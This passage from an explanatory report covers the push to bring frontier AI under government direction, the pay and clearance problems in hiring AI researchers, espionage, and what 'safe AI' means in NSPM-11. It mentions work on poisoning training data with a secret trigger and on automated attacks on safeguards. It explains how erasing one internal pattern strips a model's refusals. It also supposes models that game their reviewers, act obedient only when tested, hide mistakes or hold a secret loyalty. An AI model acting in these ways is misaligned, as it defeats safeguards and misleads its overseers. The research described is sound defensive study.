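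A government can direct work through contracts, though not every contract gives it that control. The Commission recommended that Congress let officials sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted a "DX rating" for the AI industry's supplies, which would make suppliers fill the government's orders before anyone else's. Kuiken told Axios that the project would have to consist of contracts with AI companies, as the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project had. General Leslie Groves of the US Army directed the Manhattan Project even though private firms built and ran its main plants. A Pentagon contract to use a chatbot doesn't give any officer comparable authority.

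Aschenbrenner doubts that the military will employ AI researchers directly, and suggests that the labs might contract with the Pentagon the way Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Allowing for contracts makes his forecast more plausible but harder to test. Boeing designs fighter jets to the military's specifications and can sell them only where the government allows, whereas a frontier lab designs a general model for the public and then offers the military a version of it.

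Vinh Nguyen's half of Nguyen and Horowitz describes how a government can get leverage over technology it doesn't own. It can offer contracts, share intelligence about threats, and end a contract if a company disables or alters a system without approval. It also brings in several rival suppliers quickly so that no single company becomes a choke point. This counts against Aschenbrenner's expectation that the leading labs will merge, because a government that worries about depending on one company has a good reason to keep them separate.

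Hendrycks and colleagues accept that AI could give one state overwhelming power, but think this makes a Manhattan Project for AI dangerous. Satellites could easily spot a huge compound in the desert, and China would be unlikely to wait while the United States tried to gain permanent dominance. It could attack the project's computers or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this threat of sabotage "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Aschenbrenner could reply that rivals can sabotage private data centres too, and that this would be easier with private guards protecting them. Still, a government that takes the threat seriously might prefer several companies in several places to one national project.

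China is a hard case for the argument that governments with the means to take over AI labs will do so. The Chinese government has more power over its companies than the American government has, so it should have taken over its labs first. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has less need to seize its labs because it can already steer them through registration rules, state purchasing, access to computing power and the Communist Party's own channels. Formal ownership could also drive away engineers and slow the work down. On this view, a government takes over a lab only when its other tools fail, which will rarely happen if it has many of them.

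### How the forecasts have done

Aschenbrenner gave enough detail for a fair comparison with events. He expected the project to start between late 2026 and 2028, so his deadline hasn't passed.

| Predicted step | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Officials ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI | Happened early: the Commission proposed one in November 2024 |
| A frightening demonstration of what AI can do | Happened in cybersecurity, with Mythos |
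| Labs work with the Pentagon as large defence contractors do | Partly: contracts, classified networks and engineers inside agencies |
| The leading labs merge into one national effort | Has not happened |
| Congress provides trillions of dollars | Has not happened |
| A few hundred core researchers move to a secure site | No public sign |
| Democracies pool their efforts | No public sign, and the June export letter applied to allies' citizens too |

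The steps that have happened concern attention, access and security, but none of the steps that would amount to a government project have happened. Aschenbrenner expected AI to outdo PhDs at solving problems by 2025 or 2026, and according to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's o3 model was beating PhD-level experts on advanced science questions in 2025. The technology has kept pace with this part of his forecast, while public funding and direction have lagged. This counts somewhat against his view that progress in AI would lead governments to fund and direct it, though he expected them to act late and suddenly.

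Aschenbrenner also warned in June 2024 that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reports. This prediction is nearly impossible to check, because neither successful spies nor their victims have much reason to announce a theft. The June 2026 crisis began with a way around a model's safeguards rather than the discovery of a spy.

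Congress has not created the programme the Commission wanted. The closest match is the Genesis Mission, but it covers AI for science rather than a race to AGI, and it began without a budget. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with AI companies are far too small to count as such a programme.

Garfinkel's expectation has held up best. Private money still pays for frontier AI, and the US government became much more active once models began to look dangerous. His forecast was also the vaguest, with no date or list of steps, which made it easier to get right. The anonymous participant has also been right so far, since governments have bought AI without leading its development.

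The Cairo Review predicted that the United States government would first learn more about the models, then set conditions on their use, then bring the labs into military and intelligence work, and take over the labs only in a crisis. The first three steps have begun, but out of order. The labs' classified work expanded in 2025 and 2026, after the government had dropped its only binding rule on reporting safety tests. The Pentagon came to rely on frontier models before any agency had a legal right to inspect them.

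The most direct move towards public ownership had little to do with any of the premises. When President Trump took up the idea of government stakes in June 2026, he spoke of making the public partners in the AI companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The attraction was the money Americans might make, according to Hale (2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). On 30 October Ackerman was still calling for nationalisation, which had not yet happened.

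### What would count as the argument failing

Aschenbrenner's broadest claim is that the national security state will become heavily involved "in one form or another". Almost any outcome would fit this claim, including the situation in December 2026. A useful test has to rely on his more specific predictions and consider government funding and direction separately.

A reasonable threshold for government funding would be public money covering a tenth of what the leading American developers spend. Based on planned spending for 2026, that would be roughly $80 billion a year, nearly thirty times what the White House requested for AI research. Purchases of finished products shouldn't count, since a customer isn't paying for development in the same sense. The clearest sign of government direction would be an official with the power to order a frontier lab to start or stop a training run. Power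 over releases alone wouldn't be enough, because a lab could still train whatever it liked and use the results internally.

Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project will have failed if, by the end of 2028, AI can do nearly all the work of the best human researchers while the labs still compete with each other, rely on private funding and choose their own training runs. That outcome would also seriously weaken the argument behind the forecast, because the government would have left development to the companies even though the advantages were plain. If AI falls well short of that level by 2028, Aschenbrenner will have been wrong about the date, but the argument will remain untested. A government takeover after a disaster would support his conclusion but leave his reasons in doubt, since governments seize control of many things in emergencies, including banks and railways that offer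 no military advantage.

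## How governments, companies and defence bodies compete for AI researchers

Although a government can order a frontier lab to deliver a product, it can't make the lab's researchers stay and build it. Any agency that wants to direct frontier AI, or just to check what a company has told it, needs people who understand in detail how these models work, and most of them already have very well-paid jobs.

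Few researchers know how to train frontier models, because the main way to learn the work is to do it. Someone who has seen a huge training run go wrong and worked out why probably did so at a frontier lab, since few other employers can afford the run. Universities produce plenty of graduates who know the theory but can't give them the same practice. Governments therefore have to recruit partly from the companies whose models they buy and test.

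Employers compete for AI researchers on pay, access to computing power and models, sense of purpose, and freedom to publish or leave, but none is best on all four.

| Employer | Pay | Computing power and models | Purpose | Freedom to publish or move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Highest, usually with shares | Can train and alter its own unreleased models | Direct influence on a leading model, within a business | The company decides what to publish; leaving early can mean losing shares |
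| Civilian test body (UK AISI, CAISI) | Civil service pay, sometimes with a supplement | Early access to several companies' models, but little say in how they are trained | Public protection | Often good, but some findings stay private |
| Defence or intelligence body | Civil service or military pay | Secret data and secure computers, mostly with models bought from companies | National defence | Weakest, because much of the work is secret |

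Civilian test bodies offer researchers better access to models than their budgets would suggest. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a 2026 job advert for researchers who attack models' safeguards, offers early access to several companies' unreleased models and plenty of computing power. A researcher at Anthropic knows Claude far better than any outsider, but has no comparable access to OpenAI's unreleased models. The advert also promises "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure" and the chance to publish. Adverts are written to attract applicants, but the promise about publishing has some support, since the team has published work on automated attacks, data poisoning and the misuse of AI agents.

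Defence bodies can offer problems and data that universities and most companies can't, such as the chance to study how an AI system copes with real intercepted communications. Some people want to serve their country and will accept a lower salary to do it. Others would refuse military work whatever the salary, so defence bodies recruit from a smaller pool.

How easily researchers can change employers depends on their contracts and local law. California does not enforce most non-compete clauses, which is one reason researchers there change labs so often. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some departing staff in Britain to non-competes of up to a year on full pay. Shares can also encourage researchers to stay, because labs usually hand them over in stages.

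### Five years' earnings for one researcher

Some researchers with a doctorate, a few years' experience and a good publication record could get an offer from a frontier lab, UK AISI or a US federal agency.

UK AISI's advert lists five pay levels, from £65,000 to £145,000. This researcher might enter at the middle level, which pays £105,000 to £115,000. In the United States, the researcher might get the lowest salary in grade 15, the top grade of the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale. That salary is about $169,000 in Washington, according to *Salary Table 2026-DCB* from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency.

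Labs are less open about total pay. In 2025, Anthropic advertised salaries from about $315,000, excluding shares, for alignment and interpretability researchers. That is a cautious figure for 2026, since competition for these researchers has not eased. Shares can be worth much more than the salary. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. The table below includes a more modest case, in which the shares are worth as much as the salary.

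The sums leave out pay rises, tax, bonuses and pensions, and assume that a pound is worth $1.33.

| Job | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab, salary only | $315,000 | $1,575,000 |
| Frontier lab, with shares equal to salary | $630,000 | $3,150,000 |
| US federal agency, start of grade 15 | $169,000 | $846,000 |
| US federal agency, usual maximum | $197,200 | $986,000 |
| UK AISI, middle level | £110,000 ($146,000) | £550,000 ($732,000) |
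| UK AISI, top level | £145,000 ($193,000) | £725,000 ($964,000) |

On salary alone, the lab pays nearly twice as much as the federal agency and a little over twice as much as UK AISI. Counting the shares, it pays roughly four times as much as either. Even a researcher paid the usual federal maximum for all five years would earn about $590,000 less in salary than at the lab.

Some of these assumptions overstate the labs' pay advantage. Shares in a private company can lose value, and their owners may have to wait years to sell them. San Francisco is expensive to live in. UK AISI also pays 28.97 percent of base salary into a pension. At the middle level, this would add about £89,000 over five years, which narrows the gap but does not close it.

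Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Meta had offered Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's work on AI models, a package worth more than $200 million over several years. No civil service could match that, and probably none should try. It is more useful to compare government and company pay for the hundreds of capable researchers who will never get such an offer.

Governments can realistically hire people early in their careers, academics, and people who already have enough money. UK AISI's salaries look generous compared with a university's. In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered £45,505 to £51,465 for a job in its defence and national security team, in a unit that belongs to the government's Laboratory for AI Security Research. In July another defence research post there paid up to £58,482 on a fixed-term contract. UK AISI's middle level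 pays about twice as much as either post, though the two posts may suit less experienced people.

Governments find it hardest to hire mid-career researchers who have unvested shares and a mortgage. These researchers are also the most likely to have run the experiments that a government wants to understand. Lower pay may help to select people who care about the public purpose of the work, but it also selects people who can afford to accept a lower salary.

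### Special pay and hiring powers

UK AISI pays researchers more than the ordinary civil service scale allows by adding a technical allowance to base salary. At its top level, base salary is £74,605 and the allowance adds £70,395. The government can therefore almost double a researcher's pay without raising the salaries of other officials at the same grade. Pension contributions apply only to base salary, though, so the total package grows by a smaller proportion than pay does.

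American agencies have less room to raise pay. Congress caps General Schedule pay at the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule, the scale for senior political appointees. That rate is $197,200 in OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX*. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*, the top three steps of grade 15 all pay $197,200, so experienced staff who reach the first of them get no raise from the next two.

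A separate power, called critical position pay, lets agencies offer more for a limited number of jobs that need exceptional expertise. This pay is usually capped at $253,100, the rate for cabinet secretaries (level I of the Executive Schedule). That is still about $62,000 below the bottom of Anthropic's advertised range. Bonuses help, but federal law also limits most employees' total pay in a year.

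Uniformed service pays no better. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Annual Military Basic Pay* puts the 2026 limit on basic pay at $184,900 for colonels and everyone below them, and $228,000 for generals. Officers also get housing and other allowances, but nothing comparable to the shares that labs give their employees.

In NSPM-11, the president told agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit technical AI staff faster. The memorandum did not create a new pay scale.

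Pay rules are probably a bigger obstacle for the Pentagon than money. Raising the pay of 100 researchers from the start of grade 15 to the lab package in the table would cost about $46 million a year. That is about 0.005% of the Pentagon's budget of around $1 trillion, but nearly all of the $48 million requested for dedicated AI research in 2026 at NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Congress could change the rules for both, but it would have to accept some testers earning more than the president's $400,000 salary.

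Agencies can also borrow staff from companies and universities. These staff can keep their outside salaries, so the federal pay limit matters less. Anthropic assigned technical staff to work alongside government evaluators after the June 2026 dispute over its models, and OpenAI's Pentagon contract now provides for company engineers inside the military. The government gets expertise it couldn't otherwise afford, but the people providing it work for employers with an interest in the government's decisions.

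### Tech Force and War Force

The largest federal recruiting effort is the US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched in December 2025 to bring early-career technology workers into government for two years. It aimed to hire 1,000 people in its first group, and by November 2026 it had "just about 500 engineers" at work, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor, OPM's director, said the programme was going really well.

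OPM began offering Tech Force candidates to agencies around April. By May the programme had hired about 200 people, but only ten had started work. By June about 60 had started. The long wait between an offer and a first day matters because a company can hire someone within weeks. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said in June that agencies would need to fix their slow onboarding even if Tech Force found good candidates.

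Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approval programme for cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn in August that the legal preference for veterans had made Tech Force hiring difficult. His agency then placed him on leave for a time, which FedScoop attributes to the post. A researcher who is used to arguing in public might reasonably consider this risk when deciding whether to take a government job.

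The government was also recruiting after a period of deliberate cuts, which had caused some of its shortage of talent. *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* (Newhouse, 2026) describes OPM's return to methods that the Biden administration had used, including job sites for students and shared adverts for several agencies. In July Kupor told graduates of the US Digital Corps, an older fellowship for young technologists, that "this government has starved for talent" (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*).

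OPM has put most of its effort into young workers. In August it told agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans, and set a target for at least 33 percent of outside hires to be early-career (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). This focus fits the pay figures, since a new graduate gives up less by taking a federal salary than someone with five years at OpenAI does. The graduate may also gain more from the experience.

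The Pentagon's version, War Force, operates under Tech Force and began at the end of June 2026 (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). It aims to recruit hundreds of engineers with skills in AI, machine learning, automation and data systems (Jamison, 2026, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*). The young recruits serve for two years, with advertised access to "policymaking and national-scale impact" (Tucker, 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*). The Pentagon can't compete on pay, so it offers purpose and early responsibility instead.

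More programmes of this kind are likely. Kupor has said he plans department-specific tracks (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*), and NASA has had its own since March.

### People who use AI and people who study it

Few of the 500 Tech Force engineers are likely to be AI researchers. The Pentagon describes War Force as part of a plan to automate and improve government technology (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers*). An engineer on such a project might connect a company's model to the Army's maintenance records so that a mechanic can ask which trucks need new brakes. The engineer would have to know about databases, security and what mechanics need, but nobody on the project would have to know how the model was trained.

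A frontier researcher works on the model itself. UK AISI's red team asks for people who have trained, adapted or evaluated large language models and published in leading machine learning venues. Its sample projects include building a system that automatically attacks a model's safeguards, and studying how an attacker could poison training data so that a model behaves normally until a secret trigger appears.

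The two groups overlap. UK AISI also hires research engineers, who build the software needed for large experiments, and a strong Tech Force engineer could move into that work. Engineers who use AI every day also make the government a better customer, because they notice when a product fails. But they can't tell a minister whether an unreleased model has learned to hide dangerous abilities from its testers.

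In NSPM-11, the president ordered a training curriculum so that staff across the national security agencies can use AI and understand its limits. The memorandum also tells agencies to prioritize research on making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Agencies can train the staff they already have, but they need researchers for the second task, and Tech Force's headcount is poor evidence that the government is finding them.

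### The expert reserve and the Army's part-time executives

In NSPM-11, the president also told OPM's director to begin work on an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", a body of specialists outside government whom federal agencies could call on as needed. The deadline was 3 October 2026, 120 days after the memorandum.

By early December, there was no public sign that the reserve had any members. OPM may still have met its deadline, because the president only required it to "initiate efforts". *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*, a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, treats the reserve as a proposal.

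If the reserve's members only give advice by telephone, it could start quickly but would have little access to secret work. If they are to examine a dangerous model during a crisis, they need clearances beforehand, and their employers have to release them on short notice. But a crisis that calls for the reserve would probably also keep the same experts busy at their own labs.

The Army has already tried something similar with executives. In June 2025 it made four technology leaders lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research. The Army wanted part-time advice on adopting new technology, and commissioned them directly at a rank that officers normally take well over a decade to reach.

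Commissioning executives who keep their main jobs avoids the pay problem almost entirely. But the Army gets only a few days a year from people who mostly manage others, and it can't build a research team that way. Palantir was already a large Army supplier, so the commissions also brought company leaders closer to a customer.

### From the Pentagon to OpenAI

Driscoll moved in the opposite direction a year later. He left office in September 2026 after about 18 months as Army secretary, following reported clashes with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. On 2 November OpenAI announced that he would become its senior counselor for national security modernization, a new post. He is to advise governments and industry on using AI, focusing particularly on American allies, and help OpenAI's own teams understand what security agencies need.

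Driscoll's value to OpenAI comes mainly from his experience of government. *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes how he had pushed the Army to buy low-cost drones and use commercial software instead of custom-built systems. He knows why officers reject a product and which rules slow purchases. Gwanhoo Lee, a technology professor at American University, told Rogelberg that OpenAI was continuing a trend of hiring significant officials to strengthen its business with government. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former NSA director, had joined OpenAI's board in June 2024.

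Lee also thought the appointment could raise conflict-of-interest concerns. An official who hopes for a job at a company might favour it while still in office, and after leaving might use old friendships or inside knowledge to win it contracts that a rival deserved. Nothing in Rogelberg's account suggests that Driscoll did either, but a gap of two months does little to reassure outsiders.

Federal ethics law deals better with the second worry than the first. It limits former senior officials' contacts with their old departments for a year or more, and permanently bars them from representing a company on specific matters they handled personally, but it doesn't stop them from taking the job. A longer ban might prevent some favours, but it would also make public service less attractive to people who expect to return to industry.

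Researchers who move between a lab and a test body can raise a similar concern. A former OpenAI employee is one of the few people who know where to look for problems in an OpenAI model, but may also own OpenAI shares and have friends on the team that built it. UK AISI's technical staff include people who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute would be much weaker without them, so having them sell their shares and stay out of decisions about a recent employer seems better than a ban on hiring them. Moving into government also carries political risk, as the removal of Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, from CAISI showed.

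### Getting a security clearance

Pay influences who wants a government job, but security rules also limit who can take many of these jobs. In the United States, people can't apply for a security clearance on their own; an agency or approved contractor has to sponsor them, usually after making a job offer.

The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, travel, debts, drug use, and relatives and friends abroad. Investigators check records and interview people who know the applicant. The most sensitive posts may also require a polygraph test. Finally, an official weighs the results against 13 guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, money problems and criminal conduct. A foreign spouse or an old debt can lead to more questions and a longer wait, but it doesn't automatically disqualify anyone.

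The Pentagon agency that investigates most applicants for security clearances took about eight months on average to finish a Top Secret case in 2025. An AI lab may release two new models in that time. Some candidates can start earlier on an interim clearance, while others do unclassified work as they wait or take a different job.

UK AISI's minimum vetting is lighter. Everyone needs a criminal record check and a baseline security check, and the institute strongly prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorist check. But the institute's *Research Scientist*, a 2025 advert for chemical and biological risk work, makes employment conditional on Developed Vetting, the most demanding of Britain's usual clearances. Matching the clearance to the job seems sensible, because someone who studies whether a model can help make a pathogen will see material that a person testing ordinary jailbreaks never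 needs.

### Citizenship and export rules

With rare exceptions, only American citizens can get a US security clearance. Most permanent federal civil service jobs also require citizenship, even when the work isn't secret. UK AISI, by contrast, says in its advert that it may be able to hire people of any nationality. Higher British clearances usually require several years of UK residence, typically about ten for Developed Vetting.

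A Brazilian researcher who has just finished a doctorate in London could join UK AISI's red team after fairly basic checks. To get a US security clearance, she would normally have to become a citizen, which means getting a visa, then permanent residence, then waiting five more years to apply for citizenship. She could work at a frontier lab in San Francisco long before that.

The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and found that 42 percent of top-tier researchers were working outside their home country in 2022, down from 55 percent in 2019. It counted the country of a person's first degree as home, which is only a proxy for birth or citizenship. Of the top-tier researchers at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States.

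A citizens-only rule would not necessarily exclude 63 percent of top researchers in America, because many have since become citizens and some Americans study abroad. The data are from 2022, and labs have published less since then. Still, excluding even a quarter of such a small pool would seriously limit hiring, especially when the agency can't outbid other employers for the rest.

Export law can also affect foreign staff at private companies. When a company in the United States shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. The company may then need a licence, even though nothing has left the country. Permanent residents are generally exempt, as is technology the company has already published.

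These rules usually affect a few sensitive technologies. But in June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department to Anthropic kept even the company's own foreign employees from its two newest models for two weeks. This gave every foreign researcher at an American lab reason to wonder whether Commerce could one day shut them out of their own work.

The government's stated policy on foreign talent has also changed. President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security made it a priority to help skilled foreign AI workers come to the United States. NSPM-11 replaced that memorandum, and its public text has no similar provision.

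### Espionage and the case for limits

One argument for restricting access is that insiders can easily get past other defences. A lab can encrypt its weights and guard its data centre, but its own engineers still have to work on the system. They can also take ideas without copying a file. A spy may need to remember only a page of explanation to steal a new training method that halves the computing power needed.

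Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that foreign spies were targeting American AI labs and that US agencies hadn't kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Foreign governments can also pressure researchers who don't want to spy, for example by threatening their parents back home.

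In the best-documented case, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who worked as a software engineer at Google, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Prosecutors said he had copied text from internal files into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the systems that link them into supercomputers. While Ding was in China working on his own ventures, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office to make it look as if Ding was there.

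A ban on hiring Chinese citizens would have kept Ding out, but closer monitoring of file transfers or checks on who was using his badge might also have stopped him. Citizenship is also a poor guide to loyalty. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, two of the most damaging spies in American history, were both US citizens with security clearances.

Vetting individuals is more precise than excluding whole nationalities. In NSPM-11, the president allowed the security agencies to help willing AI companies vet their staff. If many labs accept, private researchers could face some of the questions that government applicants face. That would probably catch some real risks, but it could also drive away innocent people who have relatives in China. An applicant who fails a company's check may also have fewer rights than one who fails the government's.

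The United States has harmed itself before by driving away foreign talent. Qian Xuesen helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a leading American rocket research centre. In 1950 the government revoked his security clearance because it suspected him of communist ties, and it then held him under partial house arrest for years. He left in 1955 for China, where he led the missile programme. The Manhattan Project provides evidence for both sides of the argument. It depended on refugees such as Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, but another of its foreign-born physicists, Klaus Fuchs, gave its secrets to the Soviet Union. Excluding all foreigners would have kept Fuchs out, but it might also have prevented the project from building the bomb.

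Restrictions should probably depend on how sensitive the information is. People who can copy a frontier model's weights, or who know the details of an unpatched flaw in a power grid, need strict checks, but someone who studies why a small public model gives false answers does not.

### Reported limits on Chinese researchers' travel

Chinese authorities fear that the country's AI researchers will leave or reveal what they know abroad. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials worried that travellers might give away confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. They believed this had happened to Huawei's Meng Wanzhou, whom Canada arrested in 2018 at America's request.

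A month later, The Information reported that some employees of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek could no longer travel abroad freely, and that its parent company was holding their passports. Both reports relied largely on unnamed sources. The first described advice rather than a formal ban, although a Chinese executive might find it unwise to ignore it.

The espionage argument for these limits is much the same as the American one. A DeepSeek engineer at a conference in California might reveal too much or accept a job, and it is simpler to prevent the trip than to monitor the engineer's conversations.

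But travel limits also make coming home less attractive. A Chinese researcher in America may be willing to spend a few years at a lab in Hangzhou if she can later return to Stanford. If the lab will keep her passport, staying in America is safer. Most already stay. Carnegie researchers followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019, and 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

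## What defence bodies mean by safe AI, and what safety researchers mean

A researcher who leaves a frontier lab for a defence body may find that both employers want "safe" AI but mean different things by it. People use the word for at least four properties. A model that uses drone footage to mark missile launchers on a map, for example, could have some of them without the others.

The model is reliable if it works as required, which here means finding the launchers and not marking water tankers. It is secure if enemies can't steal or corrupt it, for example by adding doctored images to its training data so that it ignores any launcher with a painted stripe. It is aligned if it pursues its designers' aims. A misaligned version might have learned to mark whatever its reviewers tend to approve, and nobody would notice as long as the reviewers' judgment was good. Limits on harmful use restrict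 what people may do with a working model, such as a rule against using it to surveil a protest march.

Defence bodies have long experience with reliability and security. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025), for example, describes a provision requiring the defence secretary to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for military AI. Safety researchers at frontier labs tend to work on alignment, and on the safeguards that stop a public model from helping someone make a nerve agent. The two groups share some problems. An attacker who plants a secret trigger in a model has breached its security, and the resulting model is also misaligned.

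### The four properties in NSPM-11

The full title of President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security included the words "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness" (*National Security Memorandum on AI*, in AGORA, a database of AI policies). NSPM-11, which replaced it, doesn't contain the word "safety." The White House instead requires military and intelligence AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term.

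| Property | Definition in NSPM-11 | Sense of "safe" that it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs "as required, without failure, under given conditions" | Reliability |
| Robustness | It maintains "a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including unintended ones | Reliability and part of security |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives" | Alignment with whoever sets the objectives |
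| Controllability | People can monitor it and "take corrective action as needed" | A backstop when reliability, security or alignment fails |

Robustness covers part of security because an enemy will create unusual conditions on purpose, for example by draping a launcher in netting. Theft and tampering come under a separate definition of "AI security".

Steerability is the closest of the four to what alignment researchers study. Because its definition refers to a system's internal behaviour, a model that only acted obedient during tests wouldn't meet it on a strict reading. But the definition doesn't specify who chooses the objectives or whether they have to be good.

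Controllability also depends on who controls the system. NSPM-11 bars companies from altering military systems without the government's approval, so a lab that discovered after delivery that its model was hiding mistakes would have to wait for approval before sending a fix. The military has good reason to fear a supplier that can switch off its systems in wartime, but a safety researcher would still want approval for fixes to take hours rather than weeks.

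None of the four properties limits harmful use. The president dealt with that separately, by forbidding the national security agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and by making commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. The privacy advocacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that this is far too vague. It points out that the Biden memorandum came with a framework that prohibited certain uses and required extra scrutiny for others, while NSPM-11 has no equivalent. That is a fair criticism of the public text, but the president also ordered an updated directive on autonomous weapons, a governance policy and a classified annex, all within 90 days, and any of these could contain more specific limits.

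### A targeting system that always obeys

Suppose a commander has a targeting system that always does what she orders. If she orders a strike on a launcher, it finds the launcher and hits it. The system is reliable and steerable, and it is controllable as long as she can see what it is doing and call off a strike.

It is unclear whether a perfectly obedient system would be secure. The system has to identify its commander, and it would obey an enemy who stole her login just as completely. If the enemy ordered an attack on the commander's own fuel depot, a human crew might question the order, but the system would carry it out.

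Whether a perfectly obedient weapon is aligned depends on how broadly one uses the word. If its designers wanted obedience, it is aligned in the sense that this reference uses. Some researchers mean something broader, such as acting in the interests of everyone affected, and the weapon fails that test when it obeys a bad order. Literal obedience is a problem even under the narrow definition. A commander may order a road cleared by dawn without mentioning the refugees walking along it, assuming that anyone would know to leave them alone.

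The system has no limits on harmful use, so if its operator orders a strike on a school, it hits the school. A human officer has a legal duty to refuse a plainly unlawful order.

A defender of the system could answer that the limits belong in the chain of command, with its lawyers, rules of engagement and courts martial. NSPM-11 takes this approach by holding commanders responsible for how their forces use AI. The approach works if people have time to think about each strike. In a sworn declaration from June 2026, described by Just Security, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that a government version of xAI's Grok chatbot had contributed to workflows in the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for targeting. During the Iran war, these workflows helped to deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours", or about one target every three minutes.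 The declaration doesn't show that Grok chose any of the targets, and many officers can review strikes at the same time. But it is hard to believe that each target got the attention that a commander would once have given to a single strike.

The alternative is to build some limits into the machine. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues have proposed "law-following AI", which would refuse orders to break the law. But the laws of war require difficult judgments, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. A system that wrongly refused a lawful order could get soldiers killed, and by NSPM-11's definition it would be unreliable. A more modest design would refuse only plainly illegal orders and send doubtful ones to a second officer. This would slow some decisions, but the delay seems reasonable.

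### Alignment methods work for any controller

A weapon that obeys its controller is an example of what researchers call the dual-use problem of alignment. The methods that make a model follow its controller work for any controller, so they can serve both good and harmful purposes.

In a common training method, people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. The method works the same way whoever the raters are, even if a secret police force hires them. The model learns to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions if a company's raters prefer polite refusals, or to comply if an army's raters prefer quick compliance.

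Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has the same problem. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues examined 13 openly available chat models and found that a single pattern of internal activity largely controlled whether each one refused a request. The models answered harmful requests when the researchers erased the pattern, and refused harmless ones when they added it. This work helped explain how a safeguard operates, but it also gave anyone with a copy of such a model an easy way to remove the safeguard.

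This matters most when the controller is a government. Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people can stall, leak, desert or refuse. An army of well-aligned machines would do none of these things. A researcher who finds a way to eliminate hidden disobedience in AI systems therefore also helps a future dictator who wants obedient soldiers.

There are good replies to this. A misaligned weapon is poor protection against tyranny, because it would be as likely to disobey a decent government as a bad one. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions, so a researcher who avoids the subject may not delay it by much. These replies justify alignment research, but they don't help decide who should control an aligned system. Some technical work helps more with that, such as tests that let outsiders detect whether a model has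 a secret loyalty to one person. Safeguards that are hard to remove could also restrain a controller, though a censor could use them too.

### Khlaaf and Myers West on nuclear safety

Some critics think the AI safety field has made military AI more dangerous. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse labs and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning replacing the established terms and methods of safety engineering with vague substitutes. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry. Heidy Khlaaf, its chief scientist, is a former safety engineer at OpenAI.

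In traditional engineering, safety means freedom from intolerable risk, so somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable before an engineer can show that a system is safe. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped work out how to do this for nuclear power. He recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk that people already accept in daily life. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and society should decide which ones to accept.

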